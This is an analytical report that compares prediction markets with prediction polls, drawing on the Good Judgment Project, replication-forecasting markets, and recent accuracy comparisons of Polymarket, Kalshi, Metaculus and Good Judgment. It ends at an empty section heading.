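The biggest real-money platforms have chosen order books over automated market makers. Polymarket switched from an automated market maker to an order book, a continuous double auction, citing tighter spreads, support for limit orders and the ability to grow without subsidising each market, according to *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026). An order book also lets liquidity providers change or cancel their quotes when news arrives, as *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets* (2026) points out. An LMSR price, by contrast, moves only when somebody trades. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) concludes that a market maker is worth its cost when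 counterparties are scarce, but that an order book makes the subsidy unnecessary once enough traders arrive. Manifold still uses a market maker, according to *Bootstrapping Liquidity in BTC-Denominated Prediction Markets* (2025).

A platform with billions of dollars in trading can still have thin markets. *A Portfolio Underwriting AMM for Tail Liquidity in Rare-Event Prediction Markets* (2026) examined 673 Polymarket contracts on unlikely events, priced between 0.5 and 5 cents, on one day in September 2026. Across 514 of them, buying 10,000 shares cost a median of 6.6 times what it would have cost at the midpoint between the best bid and best ask. At that ratio, 10,000 shares with a midpoint of 2 cents would cost about $1,300 instead of $200. A trader who believes the true chance is 4 percent can't expect to profit from buying that many, so the price may stay too low.

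The Project's result therefore applies best to organisations with a few hundred forecasters and many questions. Atanasov and colleagues advise against the double auction when there are about five or fewer ordinary forecasters per question, as in their trial.

### The fourth season: two systems and two kinds of crowd

The fourth season had 136 questions. The elite markets had 122 traders, who worked alone, and the elite polls had 139 forecasters in 10 teams of 12 to 16. The ordinary crowds were larger, with 404 and 430 people, although the paper's tables are inconsistent about which number is for the market and which is for the polls. All the markets used the automated market maker with the same setting as before.

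| Crowd | Polls, simple average | Market price | Polls, tuned aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecasters | 0.228 | 0.215 | 0.203 |
| Elite forecasters | 0.166 | 0.173 | 0.156 |

Across both systems, elite crowds improved the Brier score by 0.045, or 21 percent (p < 0.001). Using tuned polls instead of markets improved it by 0.015, which was not significant (p = 0.13), but that does not prove the systems are equally accurate. Elite crowds helped about as much in markets (20 percent) as in polls (23 percent). The four groups ranked in the same order on logarithmic scores.

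Among ordinary forecasters, the market price was more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts but less accurate than the tuned aggregate, as in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*. Among elite forecasters, even the simple average was slightly more accurate than the price. It was also much more accurate than the ordinary polls' tuned aggregate, so an organiser would have gained more from picking the right people than from using a good formula alone.

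The elite polls also needed less correction from the formula. The recency filter kept the newest 73 percent of forecasts in the elite polls and 20 percent in the ordinary teams, and the extremizing constant was 1.32 for the elite polls and 1.5 for the ordinary teams. This is probably because elite forecasters kept their answers current. On average, they answered more than 70 percent of the questions and made over five forecasts on each.

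### How few elite forecasters are enough?

To test how much the size of the elite crowd mattered, Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the simple average using two to nine of the ten elite teams. With two teams, or 24 to 28 people, the average score worsened from 0.166 to 0.176. Every pair of teams they tried still beat the ordinary polls' tuned aggregate. They could not do the same for the markets, because each trader reacts to prices that other traders have moved.

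They conclude that about 20 active elite forecasters can handle 100 questions over nine months. A small crowd also makes it easier to keep forecasts secret. They quote Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, as saying that the company stopped one prediction market partly because anyone who saw its prices would have had inside knowledge. A poll can avoid this problem by not showing forecasters the combined result.

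The elite forecasters may have done better through effort as well as talent. The Project put them together, gave them a title and invited them to workshops, all of which may have made them work harder. Teamwork can't explain the whole advantage, since the elite traders worked alone and their lead over ordinary traders was almost as large as the elite teams' lead over ordinary teams.

The ordinary markets had also lost their best traders to the elite group. The Project never ran a market that mixed elite and ordinary traders, so this season did not test whether a few good "marginal traders" are enough to keep a price accurate. It also did not try a double auction with only elite traders, where 122 traders spread over 136 questions might have struggled to find counterparties.

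### Calibration and discrimination

A Brier score can be split into parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty depends only on how the questions turned out, so it was 0.61 for all four groups. Lower calibration error and higher discrimination both improve the overall score.

| Group | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite polls | 0.009 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
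| Elite markets | 0.021 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Ordinary markets | 0.011 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Ordinary polls | 0.008 | 0.37 | 0.25 |

The elite crowds' advantage came entirely from discrimination, which no formula can add afterwards. Markets and polls differed in discrimination by only 0.01 within each kind of crowd.

These Brier scores are higher than the earlier ones because Atanasov and colleagues used a simpler version of the score here. For their main results, they gave partial credit for near misses on questions whose answers had a natural order. For example, a question might ask whether an oil price will end the month below $50, between $50 and $60, or above $60. If it ends below $50, the main version penalises a forecaster who chose the middle range less than one who chose the top range, while the simpler version penalises them equally.

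Among ordinary forecasters, the winner depends on which version of the scoring rule is used. With partial credit, polls led 0.203 to 0.215. Without it, markets led 0.24 to 0.25. The gaps are small and the leader changes, so these results are a poor reason to choose one system over the other.

### Extremizing the elite market's prices

The elite markets had the largest calibration error because their prices were too close to 50 percent. Atanasov and colleagues therefore applied the extremizing formula to the prices, using the constant of 1.32 from the elite polls. This turns a price of $70 into about $75 and $90 into about $95. The elite markets' score improved from 0.173 to 0.161, closing about 70 percent of the gap to the elite polls' 0.156.

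The test was fair because an organiser could have chosen the constant in advance. The same value also worked best on the market maker's prices from the third season. The best constant in hindsight, 1.75, would have given 0.158. But Dana and colleagues found that extremizing the double auction's prices did not help.

The market maker's liquidity setting may explain the difference. Moving a yes/no price from $50 to $90 cost about $40,000 in play money, four times a trader's starting balance. The median question lasted 82 days, so perhaps 40 were open at once, and moving all their prices that far would have taken about $1.6 million. The 122 elite traders started with $1.22 million, while the ordinary crowd had about $4 million. This is only a rough calculation, because traders could reuse money when they sold contracts or questions resolved. But a shortage of money would account for the elite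 markets' calibration error being nearly twice that of the ordinary markets (0.021 against 0.011). Atanasov and colleagues mention lowering the constant b as another remedy, which would let the same money move prices further.

### Does the market maker explain the earlier result?

The polls significantly outperformed the market in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, but not in the fourth season. Atanasov and colleagues attribute the difference to the type of market, since the earlier trial used the less accurate double auction.

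The numbers are consistent with this. The market maker scored 14 percent lower than the double auction in the third season, and the ordinary polls scored 6 percent lower than the market maker in the fourth. Together these results imply that polls would score about 19 percent lower than a double auction. Scientific American put the polls' advantage in the earlier trial at 10 to 20 percent.

But this calculation combines two experiments that used different questions and mostly different people. Sixty-two percent of the ordinary forecasters in the fourth season were new. If the polls' true advantage over the double auction was closer to 10 percent, the third season's market maker would have beaten the polls.

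Ordinary team polls, the double auction and the market maker all ran in the third season, so the Project had forecasts from all three on the same questions. Atanasov and colleagues compare the two markets with each other but do not report how the market maker did against the team polls that season. That comparison would show more directly, without relying on a second season, whether changing the market was enough to remove the polls' lead.

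The tie also has the same limitation as the polls' earlier victory, because only the polls had teams and a formula.

### Who ended up in which elite crowd

The Project assigned ordinary newcomers at random, but not elite forecasters. Of the 107 people who had spent the third season as elite forecasters, all in team polls, 85 chose to stay in polls and 22 moved to the markets. The Project mostly placed newly promoted people in the system they came from. All 82 who qualified through the third season's markets went to the elite markets, and 45 of the 47 who qualified through team polls went to the elite polls.

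As a result, 61 percent of the elite poll forecasters had at least a season's experience in an elite team, compared with 18 percent of the elite traders. Experience seems to have helped. In the third season, returning elite forecasters had individual Brier scores about 0.025 better than newcomers from independent polls, who averaged 0.196. If that advantage carried over in full to the combined forecasts, the difference in experience could explain about 0.011 of the elite polls' 0.017 lead. The advantage may not have carried over in full, because combining forecasts cancels many individual errors and some of the veterans' skill may have depended on working with teammates.

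Atanasov and colleagues accept that self-selection may have helped the polls slightly but doubt that it changed the result. They estimate that the relative Brier scores would have needed to shift by 25 percent for the elite markets to be significantly better. The markets were therefore probably not clearly better, but a smaller bias could still have hidden a small advantage for either system.

Elite crowds clearly beat ordinary ones in both systems, and self-selection between the systems can't explain the difference. It is less clear how elite forecasters compare with professionals. Atanasov and colleagues repeat a well-known claim that elite forecasters in team polls were more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to classified information. The claim comes from a working paper by Goldstein, Hartman and colleagues, which compared the Project's best combined forecasts with a prediction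 market for US intelligence analysts.

*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) notes that the study had no group of only elite forecasters. The Project's winning forecast combined thousands of ordinary volunteers with a few dozen elite ones. The study also changed both the crowd and the method. When both groups used markets, they were about equally accurate, and the unweighted average of the Project's forecasters was notably worse than the analysts' market. The reported advantage of about 30 percent therefore owed much to how the Project combined its forecasts and can't be credited to elite forecasters.

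### Which system finds good forecasters?

Atanasov and colleagues tested how well markets and polls identify members for an elite crowd by checking whether the same people ranked highly in consecutive seasons. They ranked poll forecasters by Brier score and traders by earnings, and left out people promoted to elite status.

| Seasons compared | Correlation of rankings, markets | Correlation of rankings, polls |
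|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| All | 0.20 | 0.38 |

Poll rankings were significantly more reliable overall (p < 0.001). With these correlations, a poll forecaster at the 90th percentile one year would be expected to rank at about the 65th the next, compared with about the 58th for a trader. One likely reason for the difference is that a single large bet can determine a trader's rank for the season.

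The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because traders who moved from the third season's double auction to the fourth season's market had to learn to trade with an automated market maker, while the poll forecasters continued with a familiar task. The sample is also puzzling because it includes 508 traders who took part in both seasons, more than the ordinary market had in total in the fourth season. It may therefore include markets that the paper doesn't describe.

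The markets and polls did about equally well at finding elite forecasters. In the third season, all elite forecasters worked in team polls. The 21 who had qualified through the markets scored 0.005 better than those from independent polls and 0.002 better than those from team polls, but neither difference was significant. Atanasov and colleagues had expected the former traders to do worse, since trading takes skills that stating probabilities doesn't.

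This conflicts less with the unreliable market rankings than it seems to. Luck affects a trader's earnings in both seasons, so it lowers the correlation between them twice. The elite forecasters' later performance was measured by Brier scores, so luck in trading affected only their selection. If skill is stable and luck is independent from year to year, the correlation between a season's ranking and skill is the square root of the figure in the table. That gives 0.45 for markets and 0.62 for polls, a smaller gap than the one between the table's 0.20 and 0.38.

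The elite sample was also small. With a standard error of 0.009, the former traders could plausibly have been between 0.023 better and 0.013 worse than the forecasters from independent polls. Atanasov and colleagues recommend that an organisation keep its automated market maker if it is satisfied with it, and that one starting from scratch choose a poll if it also wants to identify its best forecasters.

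## Forecasting whether scientific findings will replicate

The Good Judgment Project's automated market maker used play money. Researchers who study the reliability of science have run the same kind of market with real money, on the narrower question of whether a published experiment will give the same result when another laboratory repeats it. Before the new results come in, they survey other scientists for the probability that each experiment will replicate, then let the same scientists bet.

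### A survey, then two weeks of trading

Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015) introduced the design that later studies followed in *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*. They chose 44 studies that the Reproducibility Project: Psychology, a large collaboration, was about to repeat. A study counted as replicated if the new experiment found an effect in the original direction with a p-value below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. Psychologists, from graduate students to professors, first stated how likely each study was to replicate, from 0 to 100 percent. Each then received $100 to trade contracts that paid $1 if a study replicated. The markets stayed open for two weeks, with 47 active traders in the first round in 2012 and 45 in the second in 2014. Participants could not bet on replications they were helping to carry out.

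These traders, unlike the Good Judgment Project's elite traders, probably had enough money to express their views. Together they held $4,700, and moving a price from 50 to 90 percent cost about $161, or about $3,700 for all 23 studies in the first round.

The market correctly predicted 29 of the 41 completed replications (71 percent), counting a price above 50 percent as a forecast of success. The simple average of the survey answers got 23 of 40 right (58 percent), and weighting the answers by self-rated expertise lowered that to 20. Prices had a correlation of 0.42 with the outcomes, compared with 0.27 for the survey. The market's mean absolute error was significantly lower than the survey's (p = 0.015).

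### Three more projects

The next test did not repeat this result. *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics* (Camerer, Dreber and colleagues, 2016) had 97 traders forecast whether 18 economics experiments would replicate. Every market price and every survey average was above 50 percent, so both methods in effect predicted that all 18 would replicate, and 11 did. The survey averages correlated more strongly with the outcomes than the prices did (0.52 against 0.30), but the two methods' errors were almost identical (p = 0.74).

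Eighteen experiments are too few to show much about how well market prices predict replication. When Camerer and colleagues simulated markets in which every price equaled the true probability of replication, the correlation between prices and outcomes was statistically significant only about 15 percent of the time.

A second project led by Camerer repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, using samples about five times as large as the originals. According to the Center for Open Science's *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018), 13 of the 21 replicated, and the market and the survey each predicted 18 outcomes correctly. Forsell and colleagues (2019) ran markets and surveys on 24 findings from Many Labs 2, a project in which many laboratories repeated each experiment. The market was right on 18 and the survey on 16.

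Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021) pooled the four projects in *Predicting replicability*. The table gives their figures, which use rank correlations and leave out one psychology study without survey answers. Each cell lists the market first and the survey second.

| Project | Findings | Correct calls | Correlation with outcomes | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology (2015) | 40 | 70%, 58% | 0.42, 0.24 | 0.431, 0.485 |
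| Economics (2016) | 18 | 61%, 61% | 0.30, 0.52 | 0.414, 0.409 |
| Social science (2018) | 21 | 86%, 86% | 0.84, 0.76 | 0.303, 0.348 |
| Many Labs 2 (2019) | 24 | 75%, 67% | 0.76, 0.73 | 0.354, 0.394 |
| Pooled | 103 | 73%, 66% | 0.57, 0.56 | 0.384, 0.423 |

### How large is the market's lead?

The market correctly predicted the outcome for 75 of the 103 findings and the survey for 68, a difference that Gordon and colleagues found was not significant (p = 0.29). Their test treats the two sets of predictions as if they were about different findings, which can hide a real difference when the methods mostly agree. Their counts imply that the market and the survey disagreed on only 11 findings, and that the market was right on 9 of them. A test on those 11 alone gives a p-value of about 0.07, which is suggestive but above the usual 0.05 threshold.

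The market's absolute error was 0.384, against 0.423 for the survey, a significant difference (p < 0.001). But absolute error rewards exaggeration, and the market prices were further from 50 percent than the survey averages. Gordon and colleagues show the effect with a method they call simple voting, which rounds each person's answer to 0 or 100 percent and reports the share of 100s. If seven people say 60 percent and three say 40, the average is 54 percent but the vote is 70. Voting cut the survey's error to 0.39, close to the market's, without using any new information.

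The Brier score does not have this flaw. The averages, spreads and correlations that Gordon and colleagues report imply scores of about 0.192 for the market and 0.206 for the survey on the 0-to-1 scale, where lower is better. The market's score is about 7 percent lower, which is equivalent to always giving the actual outcome a probability of 56.2 percent instead of 54.6 percent. Neither score is much better than the 0.25 that comes from always saying 50 percent.

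About two thirds of that small lead seems to come from differences in calibration. If each set of forecasts had been adjusted with the straight-line correction that fitted best in hindsight, the scores would have been about 0.166 and 0.170. No organiser could have known the corrections beforehand, but the close scores suggest that the survey ranked the findings almost as well as the market did.

Both methods were too optimistic. The average market price was 63 percent and the average survey answer 61 percent, but only 49 percent of the findings replicated. Market forecasts of failure were more reliable than forecasts of success. Only 3 of the 31 findings forecast to fail replicated, while 25 of the 72 forecast to succeed failed. Some of those 25 may be real effects that the replications missed. The psychology and economics projects chose samples large enough to detect the original effect,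 but published effects tend to be inflated, so the samples may have been too small to detect the true one. The usual extremizing formula would not correct the optimism, because it raises a forecast of 61 percent.

### The original p-value

The strength of the original evidence was an obvious clue for forecasters. In the pooled data, 74 percent of the findings with an original p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28 percent of the rest. A forecaster who gave each finding the replication rate of its group would have scored about 0.198, between the market and the survey. This score is biased in the rule's favor because the two rates come from the same findings, but the result resembles the football one, where a model with two or three facts came close to the betting market.

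In *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, 39 participants forecast the results for 22 previously untested hypotheses in a social science programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The study found little evidence that they could predict the results. The researchers cautioned that the small sample or the type of hypothesis might be responsible, but also noted that forecasters have no earlier p-value to go on when a hypothesis is new.

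Market prices and survey averages are strongly correlated, as one would expect if most forecasters use the same few clues. The correlation was 0.84 across the 103 findings and 0.90 in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, where market prices helped decide which of 41 studies researchers would repeat.

### Newer results, and DARPA's 3,000 papers

*Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) applied the same design to classic studies of judgement and social psychology. The forecasts date from 2019 and 2020, with 64 traders in the first round and 50 in the second, each given $50. The markets and surveys each predicted 18 of the 28 outcomes correctly. Market prices had a higher correlation with outcomes (0.43 against 0.26) and a lower absolute error (0.40 against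 0.46, p = 0.011). The gap in Brier scores (0.22 against 0.24) could easily be chance (p = 0.415). The pooled data show the same pattern, with a gap of the same size.

The largest effort is DARPA's SCORE programme, which began in 2019. DARPA explains that the US Defense Department uses social science in its plans and models and worries that much of it may not hold up. Two teams of human forecasters assessed 3,000 papers. Replication Markets used paid surveys and prediction markets, while repliCATS put people into groups for structured discussion and then combined their forecasts mathematically.

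*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts from Replication Markets and repliCATS with the results of 37 replications. Replication Markets classified 73 percent correctly and repliCATS 68 percent, a difference of about two papers. For both, there was a 0.76 chance that a randomly chosen finding that replicated had received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one that did not. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports 78 and 76 percent for the two teams on their best-performing measures. The structured groups in repliCATS, whose judgments were combined by a formula, resemble the Good Judgment Project's team polls more than a one-off survey does, and they too performed about as well as a market. But the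 two SCORE teams recruited different people, so these results are weak evidence about the methods themselves.

The replication project on COVID-19 preprints allows a closer comparison. Its surveys paid for accuracy, and the market opened at prices based on each claim's original p-value instead of at 50 percent. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* reports these results:

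| Forecast | Error-based accuracy (higher is better) | Correct calls | Correlation with outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening price, from the p-value | 0.64 | 76% | 0.47 |
| Final market price | 0.61 | 69% | 0.41 |
| Survey average | 0.61 | 72% | 0.49 |
| Survey, five top-ranked forecasters | 0.65 | 76% | 0.41 |

Here the market had no lead, and its final price was no more accurate than its opening price. The confidence intervals for the four accuracy figures overlap heavily, so their ranking means little. Still, this result is the clearest sign that the market's advantage in the earlier projects may disappear when it is compared with a survey that pays people to think carefully.

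### How this differs from the Good Judgment trial

The replication surveys were a much weaker benchmark for markets than the Good Judgment Project's polls. In the four pooled projects, people answered once, without pay for accuracy, and the organisers took a simple average. They could not weight people by past performance because nobody had a record of scored forecasts, and a recency filter would have had no effect on single answers. The market's small lead over a simple average fits the Good Judgment results, but the replication projects did not test markets against a tuned aggregate.

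The survey averages in the pooled data include only people who also traded, so neither method had better participants. Camerer and colleagues found that this restriction hardly mattered, since the averages of all 140 people who answered their survey were almost the same as those of the 97 who traded. People answered the surveys before trading began, so their answers were independent of the market. In the Good Judgment Project, by contrast, traders could see the price when they stated a belief with each order.

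Averaging the survey with the market price did not improve accuracy, even though the survey answers were independent. The pooled data imply a Brier score of about 0.196 for a plain average of the two, slightly worse than the market's 0.192, probably because both were too optimistic and their errors did not cancel.

The order of the survey and the market could favour either method. The market closed two weeks after the survey, so traders had time to read the papers and watch one another's bets. But Gordon and colleagues found that 65 percent of the reduction in the market's error came in the first hour of trading, which suggests that traders mostly bet on opinions they already held. When Camerer and colleagues surveyed their traders again after the market closed, the average forecasts had barely moved, and their error was 0.418, compared with 0.409 before trading.

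Chandrashekar and colleagues note that a survey might also be less accurate without a market to follow it, perhaps because people who expect to bet take the questions more seriously. They recommend randomizing the order of the two, which would show how much each method's accuracy depends on the other. They also doubt that the market's small gain is worth its extra cost.

Traders bet modest amounts of real money supplied by the researchers. In the economics project, each token a trader bet could return 50 cents, but unspent tokens were worth nothing, so even someone with no opinion had a reason to bet. The surveys in the pooled projects paid nothing for accuracy, so comparing them with the markets can't separate the effect of trading from the effect of being paid.

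Little about a replication changes while people are forecasting it, either. Polls built an early lead over markets on the Good Judgment Project's long questions, but they have no chance to do so against a two-week market in which people can always trade with a program.

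## Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold, Metaculus and Good Judgment since 2022

The replication markets closed after two weeks, but several public platforms now run all year. Polymarket and Kalshi are real-money markets that handle billions of dollars a month, according to Asterisk (2026). Manifold is a play-money market with an automated market maker. Metaculus is a public prediction poll, and its *Less Noise, More Truth* describes how it gives newer forecasts more weight when combining them. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, runs a prediction poll among professional superforecasters and sells the results to subscribers.

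A columnist in Advisor Perspectives (2026) called the earlier markets "laboratory studies with narrow participation, infrequent trading and low stakes." The new platforms don't have those weaknesses, but most tests comparing them with a rival on the same questions come from companies that sell forecasts or take bets.

### Why a platform's own record cannot rank it

A platform's average Brier score mostly reflects which questions it lists, so it is a poor basis for comparing platforms. An industry survey in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* put sports at 81 percent of Kalshi's monthly trading volume and 37 percent of Polymarket's. Football games are hard to predict, and the best market in the 2003 contest scored 0.21 on the 0-to-1 scale, where lower is better. A contract on whether a stable government will fall this week might trade at $2 and score about 0.02. A platform full of such contracts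 would look ten times as accurate as one full of football, even if the same people traded on both.

*Hypermind Accuracy Report* (Servan-Schreiber, July 2026) covers 1,141 markets that resolved over 12 years on Hypermind, the exchange that published it. It measures skill as the percentage by which a forecaster's Brier score improves on guessing. Hypermind scored 50.2 percent on yes/no markets and 38.4 percent on markets with more than two answers, a gap that probably reflects the kind of question more than the traders. The report also scores a rule that always forecasts no change. This rule did worse than guessing on the yes/no markets, so "nothing will happen" was not a safe answer to their questions. Few platforms publish a check like this, and without one a good average score is hard to interpret.

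### A million contracts, well calibrated

Calibration seems to offer a way round the problem, since a platform can be well calibrated on both easy and hard questions. In October 2026, Dickerson, Gilead and colleagues at Tel Aviv University published a calibration study in the journal *PNAS*. It covered 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, spread over ten years and twelve domains, with horizons from a few hours to several years. Their abstract reports that the forecasts were highly calibrated overall, across platforms and in many domains. Tabarrok (2026) quotes the abstract in full in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*.

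Tabarrok, an economist who supports prediction markets, headed his post with the conclusion that markets are accurate. But Metaculus is a prediction poll, and the abstract reports the same broad pattern for it. The preprint, *The knowability of the future*, described the whole collection as "prediction-market contracts", which the published version changed to contracts and questions. The result suggests that both systems are accurate but does not show which is better.

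The exceptions are in areas where people are most likely to act on a forecast. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), a Russian-language news report on the paper, the platforms overstated the chances of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and understated the chances of election events. The error on conflicts fits what Dana and colleagues saw in the Good Judgment Project's market, which overpriced dramatic events that had to happen by a deadline. The error on elections is harder for a bettor to use, because the two prices in a two-candidate race should add up to about $100 and so cannot both be too low. The bettor would need to know which contracts were underpriced.

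Pooling the domains also cancels errors in opposite directions. Suppose a platform gives a 30 percent chance to 100 conflict events, of which 20 happen, and to 100 election events, of which 40 happen. Together, 60 of the 200 events happen, or 30 percent, so the platform looks perfectly calibrated although it was off by 10 points in each domain.

The number of independent outcomes is also well below a million, because exchanges split one event into many contracts. Astral Codex Ten describes a $686,000 market on how often Elon Musk would tweet in a given week, with a separate contract for each range, such as 140 to 164 times. Ten ranges count as ten forecasts, but a single tweet total settles them all. The data surely still include many thousands of separate events, so the overall finding probably holds. A domain with only a few major events, such as military conflict, has far fewer independent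 outcomes, and one war that failed to spread could account for a good part of the error there.

### Calibrated is not the same as accurate

In *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, the economics blogger Decker (2026) objected to the attention the *PNAS* paper was getting. Decker pointed out that in a sport without draws exactly half of all teams win, so a market that gave every team a 50 percent chance would be perfectly calibrated but uninformative. A market that gave its pick in each game a 100 percent chance and was wrong in 1 game in 100 would be slightly miscalibrated but useful. On the 0-to-1 Brier scale, the uninformative market would score 0.25 and the useful one 0.01.

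The objection affects how to interpret one of the study's more striking results. NEWSru.co.il reports that the forecasts were already calibrated a quarter of the way through a contract's life, when most of the relevant information did not yet exist, and that later gains came mainly from better discrimination. The preprint concluded that the future may be knowable "earlier and more broadly than often assumed." But early calibration can be easy to achieve. If a fifth of all contracts of some type pay out, a price of $20 on every one is calibrated from the first day. The published abstract drops the claim about the future and concludes that the platforms "provided informative estimates of event likelihood."

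Early calibration is also consistent with the Good Judgment Project's finding that markets lagged behind polls on distant questions, because a calibrated price can still contain less information than a poll taken on the same day. Showing such a gap requires a test on matched questions, with a score that rewards discrimination.

Decker used Brier scores to compare market prices with outside forecasts of the same events. The markets did better than every alternative he tried except sports betting odds, which are themselves market prices. The alternatives included ViEWS, a statistical system at Uppsala University that forecasts combat deaths, which he used for wars. None of them was a prediction poll, so he shows that market prices are informative, but not that they are more informative than polls would have been.

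### Central banks: 25 meetings

Good Judgment has published the most detailed matched comparison with Polymarket. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, had called his platform "the most accurate thing we have as mankind right now" on *60 Minutes*. In response, *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, by Good Judgment data scientist Karvetski, compared the two companies' forecasts of interest rate decisions. Good Judgment sells the forecasts he was testing.

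Central bank meetings suit this test because each has a clear result: the bank raises, holds or cuts its rate. Karvetski scored both platforms on all 25 recent meetings of the American, European, British and Japanese central banks for which both had forecasts. He included every day when both had a forecast, which left him little room to pick favourable days.

| Measure | Superforecasters | Polymarket |
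|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score over 1,756 daily forecasts | 0.135 | 0.159 |
| Average Brier score per meeting, 25 meetings | 0.102 | 0.126 |

The post doesn't give the scale, but it is presumably 0 to 2 because there are three possible answers. If so, the superforecasters' score per meeting is about what a forecaster would get by always giving the correct decision a 77 percent probability, and Polymarket's is equivalent to about 75 percent. The superforecasters also had the better score on 76 percent of the days.

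The 1,756 daily forecasts cover only 25 outcomes, or about 70 days per meeting. Forecasts for the same meeting are not independent, because a forecaster who judges a bank's intentions correctly in the first week will usually stay ahead for most of the other nine weeks. Even the 25 outcomes are not fully independent, since a bank that is cutting rates tends to cut again at its next meeting. Karvetski reports no significance test. His result is most useful as one more sample pointing the same way as the Good Judgment Project's result for elite crowds, whose polls also beat the market by a small margin that could have been chance.

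He also doesn't report how an average of the two forecasts would have scored. In the Project's third season, averaging the traders' stated beliefs with the market price was the safest choice, and that test would be easy to repeat here.

It is unclear how much of the Polymarket price reflected the judgment of Polymarket's own traders. Before the Federal Reserve's December 2025 meeting, Good Judgment's *Superforecasting the Fed* argued that Polymarket had merely tracked prices at CME, the Chicago exchange where banks and funds trade futures on American interest rates. If so, the comparison is largely between the superforecasters and professional bond traders, which makes a lead by the superforecasters more impressive but weaker evidence about Polymarket's own crowd. The superforecasters can also look up the CME price, just as football contestants could look up the betting line, so some of the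 superforecasters' accuracy may have come from a market too.

According to the same post, the superforecasters would finish about twice as accurate as both Polymarket and the futures if the Federal Reserve cut rates that month. In the 25-meeting test, Polymarket's score was only 18 to 24 percent worse than theirs. Both figures come from the same company and cover the same kind of question, so the difference shows how much the margin can depend on which meetings are included.

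### Inflation and unemployment: two studies of Kalshi

Bloomberg publishes the consensus of economists' forecasts for inflation and unemployment before the official figures come out. This is close to a prediction poll, except that the economists predict a figure rather than a probability, and the consensus doesn't give more weight to those with better records.

A working paper by Federal Reserve researchers and others compared Kalshi's forecasts with Bloomberg's. Fortune (2026) reports that the two were statistically similar, with errors that "are almost the same." Kalshi's own study, published in 2025 and covering February 2023 to mid-2025, found that the exchange's mean absolute error on inflation was 40.1 percent lower than that of the consensus forecast, and that the exchange also had an advantage during inflation shocks.

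The two findings are hard to reconcile, but several ordinary choices in study design could produce the difference. One is when the forecasts are made. Economists usually submit theirs days before a release, while a market price can be read the night before, after the last petrol prices and rent data are in. A study that compares the final price with the older survey would favour the market because its price reflects later news. Another is the size of the sample. Official inflation figures come out monthly, so Kalshi's period contains about 29 of them, and two or three surprises that the market happened to catch could change the average considerably.

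Conflicts of interest matter here mostly because of such choices. Kalshi earns money when people trade, and a reputation for accuracy attracts traders. Good Judgment sells subscriptions. Either company's published results could favor it without any misreporting, because a company can run several comparisons and has no reason to publish the ones it lost. The Federal Reserve researchers, who use forecasts but do not sell them, found a tie. They also saw a use for Kalshi that doesn't depend on its being more accurate, because its prices show how uncertain people are about a coming decision, while a consensus forecast gives only a central estimate.

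### Sixteen Senate races

Several testers scored the platforms on the same events in the American midterm elections of November 3, 2026. Good Judgment compared its superforecasters' probabilities with Polymarket's prices for 16 Senate races on the day before the vote. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports average scores of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket. Those figures assume that the Democrat, Mary Peltola, won Alaska, which was too close to call when the post came out the day after the election. If the Republican, Dan Sullivan, won, the scores are 0.108 and 0.130.

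Good Judgment's average Brier score of 0.086 across the 16 races must be on the 0-to-1 scale. Its forecasts gave the Democrats a 30 percent chance in South Carolina, 52 percent in Iowa and 55 percent in Kansas, and they won all three. On the 0-to-2 scale, the scores for those three races alone would add up to 1.85, but an average of 0.086 means a total of only 1.38 for all 16.

The Democrat won each race below. The last column, calculated from the published probabilities, shows how much each race added to the superforecasters' total lead in squared error.

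| Race | Superforecasters | Polymarket | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 52% | 43% | 0.095 |
| South Carolina | 30% | 26% | 0.058 |
| Ohio | 85% | 74% | 0.045 |
| Michigan | 84% | 75% | 0.037 |
| Kansas | 55% | 53% | 0.018 |
| Total | | | 0.253 |

An average lead of 0.015 over 16 races adds up to about 0.24. These five races account for all of it, and the two sources were nearly tied over the other eleven combined. Polymarket was closer to the result in Maine and Nebraska, and also in Alaska if Peltola won.

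In all five states the superforecasters had given the Democrat a better chance than Polymarket did. Errors in opinion polls tend to run in the same direction across states, and a good night for a party helps most of its candidates. So the five results look more like one correct judgement, that the Democrats would do somewhat better than the prices implied, than five separate wins. If the Democrats had narrowly lost Iowa and Kansas, which both sources rated close to even, the scores would have been about 0.095 and 0.096.

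Both sources had favoured the loser in South Carolina, but Good Judgment cautioned that events forecast at 30 percent should happen about three times in ten. The same reasoning applies to the *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026), which listed surprises in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin. Three upsets in a year can't be counted against the markets without knowing how many elections they covered and what prices the favourites had.

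In Kansas, the comparison depends heavily on the date. A week before the vote, the superforecasters gave the Democrat a 52 percent chance and Polymarket gave 38. By the day before, the superforecasters were at 55 and Polymarket was at 53. A test on October 26 would have shown a clear lead for the superforecasters in Kansas, while the test on November 2 shows hardly any.

### The midterms over ninety days

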